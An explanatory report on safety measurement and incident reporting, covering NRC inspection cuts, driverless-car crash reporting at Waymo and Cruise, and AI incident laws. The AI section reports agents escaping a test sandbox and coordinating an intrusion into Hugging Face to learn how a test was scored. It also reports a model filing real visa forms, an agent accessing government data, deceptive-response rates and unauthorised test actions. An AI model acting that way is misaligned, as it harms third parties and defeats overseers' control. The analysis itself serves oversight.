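Independent verification can catch misreporting without relying on the goodwill of those who report. Probst and colleagues could measure under-reporting only because they had medical records that the companies' safety managers did not control. The NRC used to have inspectors check owners' indicator figures under a dedicated procedure, but it decided to abolish that procedure in March 2026 as part of a much larger cut.

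### The inspection cuts of March 2026

A regulator's own findings can also mislead, because the regulator decides how much to inspect. If it uses good results to justify fewer inspections, it will find fewer problems, and the lower count will look like another good result.

On 25 March 2026 the NRC approved the largest reduction in inspections since the Reactor Oversight Process began. The agency's executive director for operations proposed the plan in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026). The plan would cut the minimum inspection time at a typical two-reactor site from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245.

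| Area | Hours a year before | Hours a year proposed | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | 30% |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | 56% |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | 38% |
| Security | 287 | 149 | 48% |
| Indicators, problem identification and event follow-up | 327 | 165 | 50% |
| **Total** | **2,018** | **1,245** | **38%** |

Some of the saving had already begun in July 2025, when the NRC told inspectors to aim for the minimum number of checks in each procedure instead of the average.

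King's main evidence was that the industry had improved while inspection hours had hardly changed. Precursors per year had fallen by about 60% since 2000. Scrams since 2020 had occurred at about half the rate of the first five years, despite a slight recent rise. The average number of findings above green per year was about 70% lower since 2015 than from 2000 to 2014, and the average for indicators above green was 86% lower.

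These are large changes, and the staff gave less weight to green findings, which depend more on inspectors' judgment. But there was no significant trend in precursors from 2015 to 2024, so most of their fall must have come before then. Some of the fall in serious findings came from changes to the security thresholds. King also acknowledged that the trends could not show exactly how many hours of inspection are enough.

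The comparison of hours is weaker. King compared the 2,165 inspection hours required in 2000 with about 2,012 today. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* calls this somewhat misleading, because the requirement had risen to nearly 2,400 hours from 2007 to 2012 before coming down. Plants therefore improved during a period of heavier inspection. National trends cannot show whether inspections helped cause the improvement, in which case cutting them could reverse it, or whether better equipment and maintenance explain most of it.

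### Does the loop already exist?

Two interruptions show that findings fall when inspections are cut back. Green findings reached a low in 2020, when the pandemic restricted inspections, and rose again as inspections recovered. Findings identified by inspectors varied much more than those revealed by a failure. In 2025 a lapse in government funding paused security inspections, and security findings fell 48%, to 64. The NRC attributed part of this drop to a change in how it inspects.

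The staff's choice of what to cut shows the other half of the loop, in which few findings lead to fewer inspections. They looked at how many findings each procedure produced, in total and per hour, and recommended abolishing five procedures performed by inspectors based at the plants. Most of the five had produced few findings. NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, a public fact sheet, justifies the cuts partly by citing areas that took many hours and produced "very few findings or safety benefits."

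King did note that an inspection can be valuable even if it finds nothing, and the staff also considered the risk of leaving each area uninspected. Findings therefore affected which inspections were cut more than whether to make cuts at all. The staff recommended a small cut in the hours spent checking for boric acid corrosion, which caused the hole at Davis-Besse, partly because the industry has done well since. But it may have done well partly because inspectors were checking.

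### A higher bar for recording a problem

The NRC also changed which deficiencies count as findings. Inspectors had used undefined tests, such as whether a problem could "reasonably be viewed as a precursor to a significant event", and the NRC's regions applied them differently. The disparity between regions peaked in 2013 and shrank after training, but the staff expected the training's effect to fade as inspectors left.

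Under the new rules, in force since 18 May 2026, a deficiency generally must have had an actual impact to count as a finding. For example, bad maintenance is a finding if it caused a scram, but usually not if it only might cause one later. A deficiency is minor, and not a finding, if the safety system stayed fully functional without any repair or workaround, though the owner must still correct it.

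In the NRC's *Summary of the Staff’s Evaluation of the Proposed More-than-Minor (MTM) Screening Criteria*, the staff argue that a green finding could previously mean either a harmless arithmetic error or a broken safety system, and the public could not tell which. That is a good reason to separate the two, but doing so doesn't require leaving the lesser problems out of the count. The staff also acknowledge that a strict test of actual impact could limit the agency's ability to track degraded equipment and repeated failures.

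The staff added two safeguards. If headquarters agrees, inspectors can record a problem that is new, keeps recurring or seriously erodes a safety margin. They can also list noteworthy minor problems in a separate part of the public report, so that later inspectors can check the repairs.

Together, the two changes will make old and new totals impossible to compare. Suppose inspectors make ten findings a year at a plant in 2,018 hours. At the same rate per hour, they would make about six in 1,245 hours. If a third of those no longer qualified, four would remain. Findings would have fallen by 60% even though the plant was as safe as before. Dividing findings by inspection hours would correct for the shorter inspections but not for the narrower criteria. To correct for the criteria, the NRC would have to apply the old ones to a sample of new cases.

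The higher bar also affects the NRC's best early warning, the cross-cutting themes, which staff identify mostly from green findings. With fewer green findings, staff will have to reset the thresholds for identifying a theme, and they have no record yet of how well the new thresholds predict problems.

### What the commissioners kept

All five commissioners supported the plan, with changes. In *Commissioner Weaver’s Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Weaver argued that plants warrant less oversight because they perform better than they did in 2000. In *Commissioner Wright’s Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Wright praised the plan's focus on issues that affect safety.

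They disagreed with the staff mainly over problem identification. Every two years, a team of four had visited each plant to examine how well the owner found and fixed its own faults. King proposed ending these routine visits and giving the work to inspectors based at the plant. The procedure as a whole had produced 972 findings in ten years, more than any other, but none of its 12 white findings came from the team visits.

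Crowell replied that this was a misunderstanding of the purpose of the visits, because if a team keeps an owner's repair programme working well, there should be fewer serious problems to find. Wright wanted the fresh view of people who do not work at the plant every day. The Commission chose an option from NRC's *Other Options Considered for the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program Revision* that keeps the team visit but holds it every three years, sends two inspectors instead of four, and covers only the corrective action programme.

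The commissioners cut engineering inspections, which look for hidden design and maintenance faults, by more than the staff had proposed. King had proposed reducing them from an average of 280 hours a year to 175. At Chairman Nieh's urging, the Commission approved one 175-hour inspection every three years, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Obadina and Siwy's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes* gives the new average as about 58 hours a year, 79% below the old level.

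This removed part of the staff's case that the combined cuts would not weaken oversight of safety culture, because they had listed yearly engineering inspections first among their four reasons. The change also means 1,245 hours is no longer the right total. NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026) budgets 64 to 81 hours for each three-yearly team visit. If nothing else in the plan changed, adding that back and subtracting the engineering hours gives about 1,150 hours a year, a cut of 43%.

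### The objections

The sharpest objections came from within the NRC. A staff member filed a formal dissent, which the agency has not published, and the sign-off sheet on King's paper marks the Region III signatory as "non-concur". In Crowell's summary, the dissenting staff member's concern was that raising the threshold for findings while ending the team visits could leave problems unaddressed until they became serious. The Commission kept a smaller team, which only partly met this objection.

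Marzano (2026), in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, objected to judging engineering inspections by the significance of their findings. Inspectors look for equipment that is close to failing, so most of what they find has not yet caused harm. He warned that the combined changes could make a proactive process reactive.

Crowell also regretted that the staff had dropped a planned overhaul of the performance indicators, which would have been the first comprehensive review since 2006. The staff had intended to improve the indicators first and then cut inspections in the areas they covered, but changed the plan after the industry said that the NRC already had access to enough plant data. Improving the indicators first would have given the agency another way to notice a decline once it cut inspections.

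Outside critics focused on security. After the current three-year cycle, the NRC plans to stop staging its own mock attacks and watch exercises run by the plants instead. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence*, the physicist Edwin Lyman compares this to professional wrestling and objects that plant managers would have a conflict of interest.

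In its decision memorandum, the Commission allowed staff to restore inspections if safety declines significantly. Restoring them would require enough trained inspectors. Crowell told senators in May 2026 that the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026).

### Which measures escape the loop?

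The NRC needs measures that do not fall merely because inspectors spend less time at a plant.

| Measure | How the NRC learns of it | Would fewer inspections lower it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scrams and losses of outside power | The owner must report them, and they are hard to hide | No |
| Precursors that began with a disturbance | The owner reports the event and NRC analysts score it | Very little |
| Precursors that are degraded conditions | The owner's tests, equipment failures or inspectors | Somewhat |
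| Equipment and drill indicators | The owner reports them | Not directly, but errors are less likely to come to light |
| Findings above green | Failures, event follow-up and routine inspections | Somewhat |
| Green findings | Mostly inspectors | Yes |

Of these measures, scrams (emergency reactor shutdowns) are the least affected by reporting rules and incentives, but they would not reveal a corroded reactor lid or a design flaw in a standby pump. The least affected measures therefore provide the least information about the hidden faults that engineering inspections were meant to find.

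Precursors cover more of those faults but are rare. If they became 50% more common than in 2015–2024, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the increase within two years only about 55% of the time. The staff plan to finish reviewing the new programme in December 2028, so a reassuring result then would be weak evidence.

The indicators for equipment and drills depend on honest, careful reporting. King supported ending the dedicated checks on these indicators because inspectors had found few errors, and very few that would have changed a plant's column. But owners may have reported carefully partly because they expected the checks. The NRC has moved some of the checking into other procedures and will verify the emergency preparedness figures every two years.

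The NRC could test this better by keeping the old inspection hours and recording rules at a few randomly chosen sites. If inspectors there kept finding problems that inspectors elsewhere no longer found, the NRC would know that its totals had fallen because it was looking less.

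## What happened when driverless cars were judged by both measures?

Driverless cars have the longest record of any AI product under both kinds of measure. California began collecting totals on them in 2014, and the federal government has required reports of individual crashes since 2021. One company, Waymo, has now driven enough miles for its crash rates to be compared with those of human drivers.

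### Disengagement reports

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing self-driving cars to report every year how many miles the cars had driven themselves and how often they "disengaged". A disengagement meant that the system shut off because it had failed, or that the test driver took over for safety. News outlets often ranked the companies by the ratio of these two figures.

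Suppose two companies with equally good software each test for 100,000 miles. One tests on quiet suburban roads, tells its drivers to take over only when a crash is close, and reports 5 disengagements. The other tests in central San Francisco, tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt, and reports 100. The first company looks 20 times better, and the second could improve its figure by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would be dangerous.

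The California DMV says in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The reports also covered only testing, so companies did not have to report disengagements in their commercial service.

The DMV dropped the reports in new rules that it adopted on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagements included voluntary and routine ones, and accepts the industry's argument that other measures relate more directly to safety. Companies must now report:

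- **System failures.** These are malfunctions that prevent the system from driving reliably.
- **Immobilizations.** A driverless car stops in a traffic lane, and someone has to retrieve it or drive it.
- **Hard braking, during testing only.** The car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more.
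- **Crashes.** Companies must report these under every type of permit.
- **Miles driven.** This gives the exposure for the other counts.

A computer can apply the braking definition the same way to every car. The definition of a system failure leaves more to the company's judgment. None of the rates account for how difficult the roads were.

For each immobilization, the company must report whether several of its cars stopped at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. An investigator would start by looking for a single cause of the stops, which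 a count would record as 1,593 events.

### The federal order on crashes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, collects reports of individual crashes under its Standing General Order. Companies must report a crash if the self-driving system was on at any time from 30 seconds beforehand until the crash ended. Under the current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company has five days to report a crash if any of these things happened:

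- someone died or went to hospital
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an airbag inflated
- a vehicle had to be towed away

For less serious crashes, companies must file monthly reports if they expect the damage to exceed $1,000. They must also report some crashes with less damage, such as those involving no other vehicle. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day.

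The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reported that the 2025 amendment, which took effect on 16 June, ended an earlier one-day deadline. The advocacy group Consumer Reports objected in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* that the amendment removed some reporting requirements and did little about companies that report too few crashes.

A crash that meets these criteria triggers a report, and NHTSA then decides whether to investigate. The reports do not include the miles each company drove, so they do not give a crash rate. A car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anything does not trigger a report, although NHTSA can investigate such incidents if it hears of them.

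### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, publishes its mileage, so anyone can calculate its crash rates by combining that mileage with the federal reports. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars had over that distance, regardless of fault, with the number it would expect from human drivers.

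| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo's crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The crash numbers follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals use the Poisson distribution and account only for random variation in the number of Waymo's own crashes.

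The human benchmark comes from police reports and traffic data for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo's researchers give more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary greatly within a city. They also assume that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to police, and raise the benchmark to account for them. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be about 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would still be 74%.

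Waymo's researchers did this work, but journals have published earlier versions after peer review, and outsiders can download the data. The first published version, covering 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes, close to the current figure. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used insurance claims instead. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) examined the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage figures, and its results agree in direction with Waymo's.

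The reduction varies by crash type. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which make up nearly half of its injury crashes. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it does not show how Waymo compares with sober, attentive drivers.

Some of the city results are much weaker than they look. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes on average over the same distance there, and by the Poisson formula they would have had a 15% chance of none.

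The same problem is greater for deaths. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, they would have about 2.7 on average over Waymo's total distance, and a 7% chance of having none. Even if Waymo had no fatal crashes, the difference would therefore not quite be statistically significant by the usual standard. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to compare fatal crashes, so it counts them together with serious injuries. The combined category contains only three crashes. Waymo also marks a case as unknown when it can't get the police report in time, so reclassifying a few cases could change the rate considerably.

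### Cruise: one crash and two failures

Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, also had favourable statistics. In April 2023 it said that, over its first million driverless miles, its cars were in 54% fewer collisions than human drivers in a comparable environment, and 73% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury. A million miles was too few to judge much about severe crashes, since by Waymo's San Francisco benchmark human drivers would have had only about 0.4 crashes with a serious injury or death over that distance.

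In August 2023, a state commission let Cruise offer rides around the clock in San Francisco. Within days, its cars had blocked emergency crews and stalled at intersections, and one had collided with a fire engine. At the time, the DMV's rules allowed no penalty milder than suspending or revoking a permit, so the agency persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

On 2 October, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. It then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

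The first impact was weak evidence against the car, since an attentive human might also have hit the pedestrian. The dragging exposed a software fault. According to Cruise's recall filing, the car mistook the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over. Cruise recalled 950 cars and estimated that, without a repair, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

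Cruise's disclosure of the crash was a separate failure. The DMV said Cruise had not shown it the part of the video with the dragging, but Cruise disputed this claim. Lawyers hired by Cruise found that its staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection but had not told officials about the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA.

In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports. That November it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. The company never regained its driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in December 2024.

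Cruise could fix the software with an update, but restoring trust in its reports was harder. A regulator that cannot rely on a company's account of one serious crash also has reason to doubt the company's crash rates, because those rates depend on accurate reporting by the same staff.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights to let children on or off. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for such buses.

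Waymo traced the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025. Its cars already had a feature to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior, and some incorrectly classified themselves as blocking a bus. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that the defect was present in all 3,067 affected vehicles. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

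NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo installed a repair between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December. But the Austin school district reported five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated its software, according to *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025). Cameras on Austin's buses had recorded 23 violations by late January 2026, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). The district asked Waymo to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times.

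At least one later violation had a different immediate cause. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

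NHTSA later opened a second inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the repair had worked, because most known violations had happened after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo also maintains that its cars are safer than human drivers around school buses. No child was hurt in these incidents, so the fault would not show up in a crash rate.

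### Did regulators overreact?

The case against acting on a few events is that human drivers are less safe. Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), so they averaged about 3.9 million miles a week in the first half of 2026. If a regulator suspended the whole fleet and average human drivers covered those miles instead, there would be about 12 more injury crashes a week, based on Waymo's figures. Waymo's passengers might walk or take a train, which would reduce the number, but a suspension could easily cause more harm than it prevented.

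One event can expose a fault in every car running the same software. If the software passes a stopped school bus, thousands of cars may repeat the mistake in similar conditions, whereas a human driver who does so doesn't make other drivers more likely to do the same.

Cruise's estimate shows how such a fault could go unnoticed when the average is good. If Waymo's cars had a fault that seriously injured someone every 10 million miles, it would do so about every 18 days at 3.9 million miles a week. Yet the fleet's rate of serious crashes would be about 0.11 per million miles, roughly half the human benchmark of 0.21. A regulator looking only at that rate would see a fleet much safer than human drivers and might never ask about the fault.

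New software also makes miles driven on earlier releases less relevant. Waymo's published rates combine all its releases, while its cars drove with the school-bus fault for about two months. Waymo tests each release before deploying it, but those tests did not prevent this fault.

The shared-fault argument justifies investigating quickly, but not suspending every fleet after one bad event. NHTSA left Waymo's cars on the road while it investigated, so it is hard to argue that the agency overreacted. The DMV's suspension of Cruise is easier to defend as a response to the incomplete account of the crash than to the crash alone. The DMV's 2026 rules let it limit a company's fleet size, area or hours, or require a human in the car, instead of suspending the company. For example, a ban on driving near schools at pick-up time would have prevented most of the school-bus risk while removing few miles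 of driving.

Investigators still have to establish whether a fault is shared. The August 2025 software release affected the whole fleet, but the remote worker's answer in January could have been one person's mistake, or the result of poor training or a badly designed question. A software update might fix the question but not the training.

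## What do AI developers measure and report now?

Companies that run driverless cars in the United States must report serious crashes to a federal regulator, but developers of frontier AI have no equivalent duty. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no single federal law aimed at such developers. Three states and the European Union have passed laws that require incident reports, but most of what the public knows about AI incidents comes from documents that companies and outside evaluators chose to publish.

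### What must a developer report?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires them to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- **Tampering or theft.** Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), alters them or copies them, and this leads to death or injury.
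- **Catastrophic harm.** A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- **Deception.** A model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

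A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same four triggers. So does Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027.

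The EU AI Act uses a broader term, "serious incident", which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The duty to report applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has this risk, a threshold one-tenth of the American one.

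The Act requires only that developers report "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines. Companies that sign it have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
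| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
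| Yearly totals | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | Not required |

The New York penalty figures come from IRMI, an insurance research publisher. In both states, the penalties for failing to report apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. EU penalties could be much larger. A company with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of €600 million.

Developers in either state must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In New York, this notice does not replace the 72-hour report, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

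The state reports can be brief. California's form asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The reports are exempt from public records laws, but the states will use them to give their governors and legislators anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents every year.

### Did the triggers cover the Hugging Face intrusion?

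In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models left the isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking ability. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares the intrusion with the four state triggers. Three require actual harm of a kind that did not occur. The fourth, the deception trigger, does not require such harm, but an incident must meet all of its conditions.

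| Condition | Did the intrusion meet it? |
|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer | Unclear. The agents got around restrictions, but outsiders did not know whether they had tried to hide it |
| This happened outside a test designed to elicit it | Arguably. OpenAI was testing for hacking ability in a closed environment, not for attacks on a real company |
| It showed materially increased catastrophic risk | Doubtful. The intrusion caused no injuries and limited financial harm |

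Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI might have had no duty to report. California officials later said the intrusion fell below the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research institute GovAI. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities.

California's first yearly total will therefore probably exclude the intrusion. A legislator who saw a total of zero could not tell whether nothing serious had happened or whether events like this one had happened but not qualified.

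### What did the investigations find?

OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the intrusion on 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

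In July, Arnold and Llerena said that the agents broke in to get the answers to the test. METR later concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. A developer that tried to prevent another attack only by hiding the answers better would leave that motive in place.

A developer could leave all of this out of a state incident report. A total would also omit these details, because it would count the intrusion as one event at most. But the investigations could not establish how often OpenAI's agents would do something similar. About 58% of the agents took part, but they were in contact and could influence one another, so the incident is closer to one failure that spread than to 700 separate ones, and the 58% is not a failure rate for the model.

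The investigations were voluntary, and GovAI notes that their limited scope left important questions unanswered. Even the EU rules do not require an independent investigation after an incident.

### How did other incidents come to light?

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that, after the intrusion, developers found similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. One detailed account can therefore lead other companies to check their own records.

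In October, Anthropic disclosed several unintended actions by its models. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one case, in which Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice form failed to load, the model found the real one on the State Department's website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August, and the department processed none of them. Nobody was hurt, so the three triggers that require harm would not have applied. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

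Another case shows why the start of a reporting deadline matters. In June an OpenAI agent gained access to data from Services Australia, a government agency, and three other systems. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government in mid-September, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which cites the Guardian. A 72-hour deadline like New York's would have required OpenAI to notify the government more than a week earlier. It would not have shortened the delay between June and August, because the 72 hours begin only when the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred.

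Australia's prime minister described the privacy consequences as minor. His government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a review that followed, including one to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents.

The US government has also asked for faster disclosure. In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, though its statement is not a law. It also put an official in charge of designing a disclosure process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for preparing for incidents and responding to them.

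Several bills in Congress would make incident reports mandatory. Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which would require developers to report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. The bill would also override some state laws on incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

### Risk reports and audits

An event triggers an incident report. Developers also review their risks periodically or when they release a model, and the law now requires some of this work.

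In California, large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state, normally every three months, a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. New York will require much the same, with quarterly deadlines for the internal-use summaries.

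Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind California's approach in *Trust but Verify*. Companies have much of the relevant expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. A developer therefore chooses most of what it measures.

Some companies go further than the law requires. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026, commits it to publishing Risk Reports. Such a report combines what a company knows about its models' abilities, its safeguards and the remaining dangers, and gives an overall judgment. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's argument that reporting at regular intervals also removes an incentive to rush an assessment before a release.

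California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a voluntary promise can become partly binding. The developer may still change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Outside checks on the periodic reports are only starting. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers' compliance from 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. These audits can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, but they do not by themselves show how often its models fail. In New York, a new research centre at Binghamton University will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state review companies' frameworks.

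### What do failure rates show?

Developers usually publish their test results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. California accepts a system card as the transparency report it requires but does not prescribe particular tests or failure rates. Developers therefore report many of the numbers in system cards voluntarily.

A failure rate is an aggregate indicator whose exposure is the number of conversations or test runs. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI reported that GPT-5's reasoning version gave deceptive responses in 2.1% of cases, compared with 4.8% for an earlier model, o3. A response counted as deceptive if, for instance, the model claimed to have done something it had not. OpenAI used conversations representative of real ChatGPT traffic, so the comparison is useful evidence of improvement. But if a model gave 10 million responses a day, a 2.1% rate would mean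 210,000 deceptive ones. Most would probably be trivial, but the rate does not distinguish these from serious ones.

Rates from different companies are hard to compare because each company chooses its own tests and decides what counts as a failure. A government evaluator can apply one definition to several companies' models. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 test runs.

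Ten of the 122 runs (8.2%) had at least one unsanctioned action, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.5% to 14%. Dividing the 19 actions by the 122 runs would give 16%, which overstates how often a run went wrong because some runs had more than one. If the actions had occurred independently, about 18 runs would have had at least one. Only 10 did, which suggests that a run that had gone wrong once was more likely to go wrong again.

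This showed the public how many opportunities for failure there had been, which the Hugging Face investigations could not do. The investigations described one large failure in detail, with no record of how many comparable tests had gone well. However, a test that runs one agent at a time could never reveal hundreds of agents coordinating an attack.

Even if the institute had found no unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, the upper bound on the true rate would still have been about 2.5% of runs by the rule of three. The measured rate also might not apply to ordinary public use, where the tasks and active safeguards may differ from those in the runs.

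### Grading whole companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, combines many kinds of evidence in its AI Safety Index. The December 2025 edition covered eight companies and used 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. Institute staff collected the evidence, and a panel of outside experts graded each company in each area.

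| Company | Overall grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |

No company did better than a D in the area of existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity.

The index is voluntary and has no legal force. It is useful mainly because it gathers scattered public information and gives companies a reason to disclose more, but its grades partly measure disclosure. The evidence on incident response in Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025), one of the index's evidence sheets, includes OpenAI's own survey answer that it was improving its programmes. The same sheet describes an agreement among developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities.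 It notes that details of how they use the agreement are unclear, so the panel could more easily give credit for the agreement's existence than for its results.

A single grade can also hide a serious weakness. A company with five Bs and an F would average 2.5 on the usual four-point scale, about the same as one with middling grades throughout. Nuclear regulators had the same worry about combined scores. The institute also organised a public call in 2023 to pause the training of the most powerful models, so companies that disagree with it may doubt its choice of indicators, even though outside experts assign the grades.

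The index is a reasonable guide to which companies have published plans and opened themselves to scrutiny, but it is weak evidence of how likely their models are to cause an accident.

### Counting incidents from the news

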